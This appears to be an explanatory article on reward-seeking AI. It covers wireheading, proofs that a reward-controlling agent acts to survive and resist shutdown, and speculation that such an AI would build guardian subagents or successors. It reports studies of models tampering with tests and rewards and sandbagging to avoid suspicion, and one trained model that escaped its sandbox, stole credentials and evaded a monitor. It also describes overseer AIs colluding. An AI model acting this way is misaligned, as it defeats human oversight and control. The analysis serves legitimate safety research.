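# Protective subagents and successor systems built by an AI guarding its own reward

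## Reward-seeking AI and the systems it might build to protect itself

A reward-seeking AI, or reward-seeker, is an AI system whose final aim is to receive high reward, whatever its designers meant the reward to represent. Reward here means the number a training process gives an AI to mark how well it did. Researchers have long worried that a capable reward-seeker would take over the machinery that issues this number and set it high. There has been less research on what it would do next. Once an AI receives the highest possible reward, its only remaining task is to keep receiving it, and it might build other systems to ensure that it does. Those systems could keep acting in the world after the AI that built them had stopped.

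### Reward and wireheading

In reinforcement learning, a system, usually called an agent, takes an action, the situation changes, and a program or a person issues a number, called the reward. Over many repetitions, the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there, so two diamonds and one rock give a reward of 1.

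The designers of this grid want the agent to deliver diamonds, but the agent receives a number as its reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. The reward channel is the hardware, software and people through which the reward reaches the agent. On the grid, it includes the program that counts the diamonds, the data the program reads, and anyone who can update the program. A capable enough agent could interfere with any of these. It might rewrite the counting program, or feed it false information about where the diamonds are, and collect a high reward without moving any diamonds.

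Wireheading means taking control of the reward channel and directly setting the reward high. The word goes back to experiments on rats in the 1950s. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that James Olds noticed a rat returning to the spot in an open field where it had received electrical brain stimulation. He and Peter Milner then let the rat trigger the current itself, and it worked energetically and persistently to do so. When McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) let rats choose between stimulation and sugar pellets in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making than Food Reward*, the animals either preferred the sugar or showed no preference, though retellings of the 1950s experiments often say the rats forgot to eat and sleep.

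Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, ran a simulated agent on a grid where it had to find a reward dispenser. The grid also had a blue tile that, once stepped on, replaced every later reward with a number of about 10^16. Agents that planned only a little way ahead sometimes missed the tile, but those with a long enough planning horizon consistently went for it. This was the right choice by the agent's own measure, because the tile gave the most reward.

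Access to the reward channel can also stop an agent from learning its task, even if the agent has no such plan. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and gave them extra reward for relieving three artificial "needs". Agents that also had an action to reset the needs at once learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. Yet an episode that left the task unsolved could never earn more than 0.75, and on every layout Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more than that. The best strategy was to use the reset once or twice and still finish the task, but the agents never found it, and their behaviour stayed close to random. These agents failed to learn, whereas the blue-tile agent worked out that controlling its reward was the best plan available. An AI that organises the defence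 of its reward would have to be able to plan as the blue-tile agent did.

### Why training might produce a reward-seeker

The blue-tile agent maximised reward because its programmers wrote it to do so. Training, rather than explicit programming, shapes the goals of modern language models. Saying that such a model "wants" reward is shorthand for saying that it tends to pick the actions it predicts will lead to reward.

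Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain why training might favour that pattern. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever in the AI led to high-scoring behaviour. For example, a coding model might be rewarded for the number of tests its program passes, plus a score from a second model that judges its work. If the coding model is motivated only to write correct code, it loses points whenever a test is faulty. If it is motivated by reward, it also satisfies the faulty test and flatters the judge, so training strengthens that motivation. The same motivation also works on unfamiliar tasks, where a collection of narrow habits may not help.

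Two other kinds of motivation can score just as well as reward-seeking, though. A schemer has a different long-term goal, and pursues reward because a high-scoring model gets deployed and gains influence. A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris leave open which of the three motivations training would produce. Scheming takes an extra step of reasoning ("get reward now, because it serves my goal later") that might never make a difference during training and so might fade. But there are vastly more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours scheming, and narrow motives are quicker to compute than either alternative, which favours kludges.

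Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then argued that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should take closely related kinds of AI just as seriously. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls the whole group "fitness-seekers", meaning AIs that pursue success in the selection process itself, or something causally very close to it. Mallen describes three main types.

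The classic reward-seeker pursues high reward on the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. An episode may be one conversation or work spread over many conversations.

A second type cares only about the return on the action it is taking now. Return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

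Here r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, and in that case this type behaves exactly like the first. The two types behave differently when training gives different actions in the same episode different credit. This type then chooses each action for the credit that action gets, which might make it harder to organise a long project, such as seizing power, that needs many actions to work together.

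The third type seeks influence through deployment, so it wants developers to deploy it even if that means getting less reward. An "honest test" would distinguish it from the first type, the classic reward-seeker. Developers truthfully offer the AI full control of its own training in an isolated container and watch what it does. A classic reward-seeker that believes the offer sets its reward to the maximum, even though the developers will probably then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker declines the offer and continues to hide its motives.

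Only an AI that accepts the offer might later need guards, and whether it does depends partly on its time horizon. An AI whose episode ends in an hour has no use for protection that lasts a century. Mallen's analysis allows for longer horizons in two ways. The AI might treat its whole deployment as one long episode, or it might replace its short-term aim with a longer-term one on reflection, because an aim confined to the present gives it little reason to preserve that aim. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) also points out that satisfying many fitness-seekers might take few resources.

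### Turner's objection and the evidence since

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued since 2022 that people who describe AIs as pursuing reward misunderstand what reward does. Reward strengthens the computations that came before it. For example, if a trainer rewards a robot each time it drops litter in a bin, training strengthens something like "if litter is in view, pick it up", and the robot becomes disposed to pick up litter. This can happen without the robot ever thinking about reward, so training that selects for reward will not necessarily produce a system that aims at reward.

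In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner (2025) applies the point to language models that cheat. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test has found an unintended way to complete the task, and it can do that without pursuing reward itself. Turner also cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Readers of the post disagreed about how widely the argument applies. One compared literal reward-seeking to people spending their days copying their own DNA in test tubes, which evolution has not made anyone want to do. Another answered that people do get addicted to drugs, and that many would probably try wireheading if it worked reliably.

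Turner has since given up the 2022 argument's assumption that a system would learn what reward is only after its goals had formed. Language models learn about reward from their training text before reinforcement learning starts, so they already have thoughts about reward that it can strengthen. Turner now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

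The pseudonymous writer gwern goes further and has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the dispute. A developer could also make an AI seek reward on purpose. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward button alignment*, describes how this might be done with a future AI that learns roughly as a brain does. The developer would wire the reward to a physical button, switch off competing drives, let the AI watch someone press the button, and then press it a few times. Byrnes expects the AI to want more presses, much as a person wants more of an addictive drug, and calls the plan terrible. This prediction comes from theory, and nobody has tried the plan on an AI of that kind.

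In a 2025 post, Turner complained that different motives can produce identical behaviour and that nobody had a reliable way to tell the motives apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of one model on invented articles and papers. The first copy's texts say that the grader (the automated process that scores the model) rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second copy's texts reverse the two. Both copies then face a coding task that they can finish only with a forbidden tool, which they have promised a supervisor not to use. If the copies behave differently, their beliefs about the grader are causing the difference.

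The researchers applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during capability training, with no safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. A companion summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a simpler case. A user asked a late snapshot for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. OpenAI has also reported that o3 and newer models reasoned more about scoring and oversight as capability training continued.

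These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training gives models only habits for doing tasks, but they are far from showing an AI whose final aim is reward. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal, and their test cannot distinguish these cases. The promise-breaking task also did not offer the model control of its reward. An AI that would take that control and want nothing further is still a hypothesis, though a more credible one than it was in 2022.

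### The core and what could protect it

Suppose such an AI has succeeded. We will call this reward-seeking AI, whose reward other things protect, the core. It runs in one data centre, controls its own reward channel, and receives the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It is about to become quiescent, meaning it will take no further action in the world beyond receiving reward. Before that, it has to decide what should protect the data centre.

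The example assumes that the core cares about reward far into the future, so the discount factor γ in the formula for return is very close to 1. When γ is 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.003% as much as a reward now, compared with 99% when γ is 0.9999. A proof about idealised agents shows that an agent in full control of its reward acts like one bent on survival, which explains why the core would seek protection.

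Byrnes considers a situation close to this one, asking what an AI would do after seizing its reward button. He suggests that it might build a robot to press the button, or build more buttons wired to itself, and that it would probably want to remove any humans who could interfere. He does not ask what would look after the buttons afterward. The core can choose among three kinds of protection, which differ in how much is left to decide once the core is inactive.

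A reward-seeking AI could protect itself with passive devices such as a vault, thick walls, spare generators or a sprinkler system. These devices may react to events, as a sprinkler reacts to heat, but they don't plan, and they protect only against dangers the AI foresaw.

Or the core could build a subagent, a separate system that independently pursues a task its builder gave it. A subagent whose task is to keep the core's reward from stopping is a guardian. In the simplest case, the guardian can choose how to pursue its task but cannot change the task or how the guardian itself works.

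The last possibility is a successor, a later system that takes over an earlier one's role by upgrade, copying or replacement. A successor can also be a guardian. The most important case is a successor that is allowed to redesign itself, because the core then leaves open both what its protector will do and how that protector will work.

Ten years later, the power company might decide to retire the line that feeds the data centre. The vault's generators would start when the current failed and run until the fuel was gone. A guardian with a fixed task would read the announcement months ahead and order solar panels, or bargain with the company for a new line. A self-redesigning successor might conclude that it doesn't understand power grids well enough, build a version of itself that understands them better, and hand over the job. A system the core had never examined would then be guarding the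 building.

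## Why an AI that controls its reward still has something to defend

The core in the data centre already receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so nothing it does could improve the present step. Later rewards are less certain, because they will arrive only if the machine keeps running, the core keeps control of the reward channel, and nobody changes the core's program. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau concluded that an idealised reward-seeker in this position would act as though its only aim were to survive.

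### The delusion box

The agents in this work are mathematical ideals that no real computer could run, but they show where perfect planning would lead. Each agent considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights each by its probability, and picks the action with the highest expected value. At every step, the reward-seeking version observes a reward between 0 and 1 and some other information about the world. It tries to maximise its total reward over a fixed number of future steps.

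Ring and Orseau then add a delusion box, their name for any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs. Signals from the world pass through the box before reaching the agent. At first the box leaves them unchanged, but each of the agent's actions includes a small program for the box to run, so the agent can have the box replace the reward with 1, whatever is happening outside. An AI that reprogrammed the hardware issuing its reward would be using a delusion box.

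The agent may be unsure whether it has such a box. Let P be the probability it assigns to having one, and r the reward it expects if it has a box and doesn't use it. An agent that tries the box can expect at least P, because it gets 1 if the box is real and, at worst, 0 if it isn't. An agent that ignores the box can expect at most

P × r + (1 − P) × 1

because it earns r if there is a box, and could earn no more than 1 if there isn't. Using the box is the better choice once P is greater than 1/(2 − r). When r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. An agent that already expects 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure, while one that expects nothing needs to be only 50% sure. A real agent might switch sooner, since the calculation assumes that trying a box that isn't there earns nothing and that the alternative goes perfectly.

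### When the world can rewrite the agent

Up to this point the agent is immortal, so it risks nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau next place the agent's program inside the environment, where other things can read and overwrite it. An outside computer runs whatever program is stored there. If something overwrites the agent, a different program chooses the actions from then on.

To see what this changes, they compare the reward agent with a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They also simplify the danger by letting the environment replace the agent's code with only one other program, the "simpleton", which always takes the same action and always sets the box to output 0.

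An optimal reward agent with its original code sets the box to output 1, so intact code means a reward of 1. If the reward is anything less, an optimal agent can't be in charge, so the simpleton must be, and the reward is 0. There are no other cases:

| Program in charge | Reward agent's score | Survival agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1 | 1 |
| Simpleton | 0 | 0 |

Both agents also look the same number of steps ahead. Each gives a score of 10 to a plan that keeps the code safe for ten steps, and a score of 3 to a plan that lets something overwrite it for good after three. Their scores match for every other plan too, so they always make the same choices, even though one of them doesn't value its code for its own sake.

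The exact match requires an agent that already knows how its environment works, and Ring and Orseau only argue that a learning agent should come to behave the same way. They also assume that the agent still receives information about the true state of the world while the box is running. The match also depends on the restriction to two programs, and this condition matters most for an AI that might build successors. If the environment could install a third program that also kept the reward at 1, the survival agent would object to the change, but the reward agent would have no reason to, because it protects its code only as far as its reward depends on that code.

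Unlike a person on drugs, a comparison Ring and Orseau raise, the agent can still observe the world. It overwrites only the reward number in its observations, so it can still reason and notice a threat. Human addicts may also want to be rid of their craving. In the discussion under *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes attributes this to people's many other drives, which the developer in his plan would have switched off in the AI. An AI with no competing drives would have no similar reason to give up control of its reward.

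Ring and Orseau also studied a goal-seeking agent, which scores once, when its observations show that it has reached some goal. It can use the box to fake those observations, but doing so hides the real world from it. It might therefore look for a safe state first, and they suggest it could find one by hiding, eliminating threats, or negotiating with its environment. They don't repeat this suggestion for the reward agent.

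The routes also fit the reward agent, because it too needs the box to run without interference. It needs this for longer than the goal-seeking agent does, because it collects a reward at every step instead of only once. It can also keep watching for danger after it starts using the box. In the data centre, the core might conceal that it controls its reward, remove the people who could switch it off, or offer its operators useful work in exchange for electricity. The equivalence argument gives no reason to favour one route over another, though the choice would matter a great deal to the people involved.

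### Shutdown and the length of the future

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a physical machine. It starts with a bear cub whose trainer rewards its tricks with fish. Once the bear is grown, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands and has no more reason to do tricks. For an AI, the equivalent of the fish is a number in computer memory. An AI that understood its own training could work out that all its past successes had led to a high number in that location, and that it could write the number there itself.

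Tampering alone might not secure the reward for long, because operators who noticed it could turn the machine off. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI maximising its reward over the whole future would have to prevent shutdown, keep its electricity supply and get worn parts replaced. They expect it to hide its intentions until it has a workable plan for taking over, and only then to tamper. They rely partly on a 2022 proof by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that tampering is the optimal policy under certain assumptions. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* had earlier described the same sequence, in which an agent neutralises every intelligent threat and then takes the maximum reward for the rest of its life.

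If the core had followed that order, it would have dealt with its strongest opponents before going dormant. Its remaining problems would be ageing equipment, natural disasters and any opponents that appeared later.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also derives both incentives by comparing rewards. An agent that is shut down gets zero reward from then on, while one that rewires its reward gets the maximum at every later step. The optimal agent therefore rewires its reward whenever it can, and resists shutdown whenever it expects a positive reward from continuing.

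An AI doesn't need to look far ahead to prefer wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) compares an agent that wireheads now with one that does its task now, assuming both act optimally afterwards. The first agent gets a reward of 1 at this step, and the second gets at most r_task, which is less than 1. The second agent can expect no more future reward than the first, so wireheading is worth at least 1 − r_task more, whatever the discount factor γ. The proof assumes that the wireheading action is always available, so nobody can ever take it away.

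If that assumption fails, the discount factor matters a great deal. Say that at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something ends the core's reward for good. The expected return is then

1 / (1 − γ × 0.999)

With γ at 0.9999, the core's return would be 10,000 if nothing threatened it, but the small risk cuts this to about 909. Halving the risk would raise it to about 1,667. With γ at 0.9, the same risk only lowers the return from 10 to 9.91, so the core would gain very little by removing it. A far-sighted core would therefore put considerable effort into reducing a danger that a short-sighted one could ignore.

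One reader of *Reward button alignment* suggested that training AIs to seek reward might help for a while if developers could keep them concerned only with the current episode, because such AIs might be less inclined to seize control of the reward process.

### The view that it would simply stall

Some people conclude nearly the opposite, that a wireheaded AI would do nothing at all. The best-known version is a tongue-in-cheek tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, which *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents as a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worries about AIs that fixate on making paperclips. Bach's "theorem" is that a superintelligent AI won't bother with any task harder than hacking its own reward function. The online post *Artificial intelligence wireheading* argues that an AI clever enough to turn the world into paperclips could more easily increase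 its reward number directly, and that it would then "brick" itself, ignoring commands and losing interest in everything else.

Some simple agents stop doing useful work once they can get their reward directly. Tomasik (2014) describes a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a lightbulb and stays there, accomplishing little of importance. The agents in Metoyer's experiments also left their task undone when they could reset their needs, but a modest penalty for resetting was enough to get them working again.

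But these agents have no plan for the future. The robot at the lightbulb doesn't consider what will happen when its battery runs down. Tomasik points out that a learner without boredom may keep exploiting one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or dehydration. An agent that could predict its own death would count all the reward it was going to lose and would try to avoid dying. (Tomasik expects AIs with a detailed model of the world to avoid wireheading altogether, because most of them would have goals in the world that wireheading would leave unmet. An AI whose only goal is the reward itself is the exception.)

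Bach's theorem covers how an AI would get its reward, but not what it would do to keep it. It also assumes that an AI would avoid effort. One commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem*, a post that sets out both sides of the argument, asked whether this meant the AI had to be lazy. A maximiser has no reason to save effort unless the effort reduces its reward. Another commenter described a scenario very close to that of the core and its guardian. An AI that hacked its reward directly would be turned off within days, the commenter wrote, but if it built another AI to maximise its reward, it could stay at the maximum until the sun burned out.

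A better argument for expecting little activity is that a core with total control of its reward needs only a working computer and some power, and competes with nobody for anything else. Fighting people might put it in more danger than leaving them alone. It could load the reward channel and a large battery onto a spacecraft and drift to where nobody would bother it. Hiding this way might be far less harmful than a takeover, but the AI would still have to plan its defence before becoming inactive, and it would have to expect the battery to last.

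Ring and Orseau's work also gives the stall view some support. They describe an environment that deletes a survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a particular action. After enough experience, the agent never tries that action again, even if it has since become harmless. An AI protecting itself could therefore settle into a narrow routine and look as if it had stalled. The routine would fail if the dangers changed, and the agent would already have stopped gathering the information it needed to notice the change.

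### Do language models take control of their own reward?

Africa and Ting tested their argument on two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward came from an outside measure of the answer's quality. In a second condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on training. In the third, the reward was the model's own grade. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

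When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, accuracy was about 0.20. Self-grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect, so some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The gap was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20, perhaps because it is easier to tell whether those answers are right. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the sums right, so a model that inflates its reward can still do its task.

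The self-grading models could give themselves full marks by writing down a number. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, coding problems and permission to edit the program that tested their solutions. No prompt suggested editing it. The models tried almost at once but failed, because they wrote new tests that their own code couldn't pass. They went back to attempting the problems, solved few of them, and then returned to the tests, this time replacing the checks with lines that only printed a message. Both models did this in all five repeated runs. With easier problems, the larger model earned enough reward from honest solutions that it never went back to rewriting the tests.

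Larger models sometimes behave similarly without extra training. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put several of them in small text-based worlds without explaining the goal. In a tomato-watering world, where an agent can corrupt what it observes, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a true score of 3.41. The difference is consistent with tampering, but the highest possible observed reward was about 55, so the model fell far short of fully exploiting the loophole.

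In all three studies, nobody tried to take the reward back once a model had found a way to control it, so the models' behaviour can't show whether they would have defended it.

Højmark and colleagues describe a slightly closer case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. The model obtained the correct answers to a task without authorisation, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This was a small case of hiding, since the model gave up some accuracy to avoid being caught. However, it was protecting only one result on one task and had no lasting control of its reward.

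The strongest experiment so far comes from Anthropic. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, in 80 environments that they knew it could cheat. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also repeatedly tried to evade a safety monitor so that it could cheat. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks.

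Qi and colleagues found no evidence that Hacker-Opus tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode. When there was no clear grader, it appeared aligned. This is evidence against the idea that an AI willing to seize reward will automatically have a drive to survive, but it is compatible with Ring and Orseau's argument, which predicts long-term defence only from an agent that cares about long-term reward. Hacker-Opus did evade the monitor, but that is consistent with caring only about the current episode, since the monitor was an obstacle to a reward in that episode.

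The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models may be far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Anthropic has warned, however, that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that its pre-release checks had failed to reveal severe misalignment in its own models.

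Tampering could also start to last longer. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that edit their own harness, the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools and tests. Each version inherits the previous one's edits, so a corrupted test can survive and further tampering can build on it. Such an agent could control its reward long enough that someone would try to take that control away. To test the survival argument directly, researchers would have to give the agent a reason to care about later versions' rewards, then try to repair the test and see whether the agent resisted.

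## When it would hand the defence to another system

An AI that controls its reward can still observe the world and act in it, so the core could look after the data centre without help. It could read the power company's announcements, answer the operators' emails and order spare parts. A guardian would be a capable new system with access to the one thing the core cares about, so the core would need a good reason to build one.

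### What a guardian could add

The core runs in one building, but many of the threats to it would start elsewhere. In the same week, a substation might flood, a court might order the site to close, and somebody might find a flaw in the software that issues the reward. The core might have to deal with these one at a time, while several guardians could work on all of them at once, and one stationed at the substation could act without waiting for instructions. The core might also be unable to do some of the work. If it was trained to write software, it may be bad at repairing electrical transformers. Building a machine that does repairs could be safer than retraining the core, because a mistake in retraining could make it lose the reward.

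*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured something like the advantage of working in many places at once. Six AI models reviewed large sets of files, with defects planted in some of the files. The models had to use subagents in half of the 1,200 runs and work alone in the other half. With subagents, they looked at 97% of the files on average and reported 70% of the planted defects, compared with 87% and 50% when they worked alone. Delegation helped even though every set of files was small enough for a single model to read in full.

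Another reason to hand over the defence is to have backups in case one guardian fails. Tim Tyler's 2009 essay *Stopping Superintelligence* is about building machines that accept being switched off. Tyler expects a machine that wants to avoid being switched off to spread its sensors and equipment widely, partly by subcontracting, in case someone attacks its centre of operations. If three guardians each have a 1% chance of breaking down in a given year, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three break down that year is one in a million.

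### Helpers that nobody is watching

Delegation might be most useful before the core is secure. Operators watch an AI they are developing and can shut it down, but they may not notice a program it has started on someone else's server.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an agent that has to work out its goal from the rewards it receives. Cohen explains the argument on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*) using a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the AI as its reward. From the AI's experience, the reward could equally be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The AI can find out which by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches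 the number on the paper, so an AI that maximises reward now has a reason to take permanent control of what the camera sees.

An AI that exists only as software would need some way to defend its reward in the physical world. Cohen and colleagues, quoted in Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, write that an agent with as little as an internet connection could start "countless unnoticed and unmonitored helpers". One helper could buy, steal or build a robot and program it to replace the human operator and give the original agent a high reward. They call this example crude, but as with the core and its guardian, one system receives the reward while another secures it.

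The passage says that such a plan exists for an agent with network access, but it doesn't compare that plan with one in which the agent does everything itself. Going unnoticed also matters most while the operators can still intervene, and it would matter less once the core had stopped them from doing so.

On Hear This Idea, Cohen imagines developers using several fairly advanced AIs to oversee a much more advanced one. The more advanced AI could offer to run code that creates a helper agent, which would take over the world and secure maximum reward for all of them forever. Cohen sees no reason for the overseers to refuse, since each would take control of its own reward if it could. They would only have to keep quiet. A single guardian would then protect several cores. The overseers would have to believe the offer, though, and they would be too limited to check the system making it.

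### Reasons to keep the job

The core would build a guardian only if the guardian made its reward safer. People often delegate because they are short of time, but the core has no other use for its time and its reward arrives whether it is busy or idle, so it gains nothing by saving itself the work.

This also means the core could build a guardian and stay active to check its work. It would have a reason to become inactive only if its activity added nothing to the defence or did harm, for instance by attracting attention.

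*Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) describes an early experiment in which an agent became nearly idle once it had help. The main agent earned reward when good objects were collected. Working alone, it took an average of 29.48 actions per episode and earned 5.99, out of a maximum expected reward of 10. With a helper, it took only 3.98 actions and earned 9.29. Early in training the main agent collected the objects itself, then the two shared the work, and eventually the helper did most of it. The main agent would collect the first object if it was good and otherwise stay still, and from this the helper could infer which objects to collect. But the researchers supplied the helper, so the main agent never had to decide whether building one was worth the risk.

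Cohen says in the same interview that once an AI is almost certain of maximum reward forever, anything nobody has done before starts to look like a bad idea, because it might go wrong. Cohen was discussing whether an AI would tamper with its own computer, but the same reasoning would apply to building a guardian. Cohen also says that an AI would act to cut its risk of losing the reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, for example by preparing for a comet. These points are compatible because a core with a one-in-a-million risk left would still act to reduce it, but would reject a guardian that had a two-in-a-million chance of turning on it. If the core delegates at all, it is therefore more likely to do so early, while its risk of losing the reward is still high.

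Having several guardians can make this danger worse. The three guardians in the earlier example protect well against breakdowns, because one survivor is enough. But if each has a 1% chance per year of turning against the core, and any one of them could end the reward, the total risk is almost 3% per year.

Current AI systems also lose information when they delegate. In Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), Diane Sarkis advises companies to fold many of their subagents back into one main agent. According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), one reason is that every handover between agents is a summary that leaves things out. Another is that each team improves its own subagent while nobody measures the overall result. A single agent that loads knowledge and tools as it needs them was often better, and usually cheaper and faster. One customer found it about twice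 as fast as their previous team of agents.

*The Harness Effect* (2026) reports that delegation was reliable only on the two strongest models tested, which scored 0.86 and 0.85. Gemini 3.1 scored 0.70, GLM 5.1 scored 0.58, and the fast, cheap models scored below 0.5. A more capable AI might avoid most of these failures. But a guardian also differs from the short-lived subagents companies use now. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals. A guardian would be closer to a peer than to a tool.

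Checking a guardian's work is also hard. In Smyth and colleagues' file-review experiment, 81% of the reviews that missed at least one file either claimed to be complete or didn't mention the gap when the models had no subagents, compared with 94% when they did. The total number of misleading reviews still fell from 276 to 183, because far fewer reviews were incomplete when the models had subagents. The study also cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. A core that did the same could believe its reward was safe after a guardian had missed something.

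### Would an easily satisfied AI bother?

A maximiser would build a guardian whenever this improved its chances even slightly. A satisficer accepts any action that reaches a set level of expected value. In a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued against relying on a satisficer to leave things alone once its reward was reasonably safe.

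Armstrong imagines an AI that values paperclips and has a target of 9. It is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximiser with the same values always chooses the action with the highest expected value, while the satisficer sometimes settles for less. If U is the number of paperclips and E means the expected value, then

E(U with a maximiser in charge) ≥ E(U with a satisficer in charge)

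unless other agents penalise maximisers for being maximisers. Now suppose the satisficer has a complicated plan for reaching its target. It could carry out the plan itself, or it could rewrite itself as a maximiser and let that carry out the plan. If the AI can easily edit its own program, rewriting may be the simpler option.

BruceyB, a commenter on the post, came up with a case in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself to reach its target. Sally, whose target is 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, since that meets her target, so before the toss she can expect

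½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

A maximiser would hold out for the 10, and could expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Sally can foresee that if she stays as she is, she will settle too soon and fall short of her target. She will meet the target exactly if she becomes a maximiser.

She could also solve this by choosing a whole strategy before the show and sticking to it, as another commenter pointed out. But then she would turn down the 9 paperclips, as a maximiser would. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations.

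Critics replied that the argument depends on how "satisficer" is defined. Armstrong's satisficer values every extra paperclip but stops looking for better options when the expected number reaches 9. A designer could instead cap the value at nine paperclips, so that any more add no value. Holding out for 10 and taking 9 would then both be worth 8.5, and Sally would have no reason to rewrite herself.

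The difference also affects which gambles an agent will take. Suppose someone offers a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips. The expected number is 10, so Armstrong's satisficer could accept, but an agent with capped values would see the offer as almost worthless. Armstrong answered that an agent with capped values is a maximiser whose utility has an upper limit. He and the main critic eventually agreed that his kind of satisficer tends to become a maximiser, while the capped kind already is one.

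The core resembles the agent with capped values, because its reward can't go above 1. It can still always try to make future rewards a little more certain, so the cap doesn't make it easy to satisfy. A core that was content with a fixed level of safety might not build a guardian at all. One reply under the post considers an AI that must never let its expected value fall below the target again. It could do this by blinding itself or turning itself off, since it would then never receive information that lowers its estimate.

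In a comment on Armstrong's post, Tyler saw a different main problem, which is that a simple way for a satisficer to reach its target is often to build a maximising helper that gathers resources. Once the helper has done enough, the satisficer stops, but the helper may carry on unsupervised. The satisficer can therefore leave a maximiser behind even if its own aims are modest and it never changes its own program. Another commenter added that the helper needn't be a maximiser to be extremely dangerous, and gave the example of a paperclip-making machine that copies itself.

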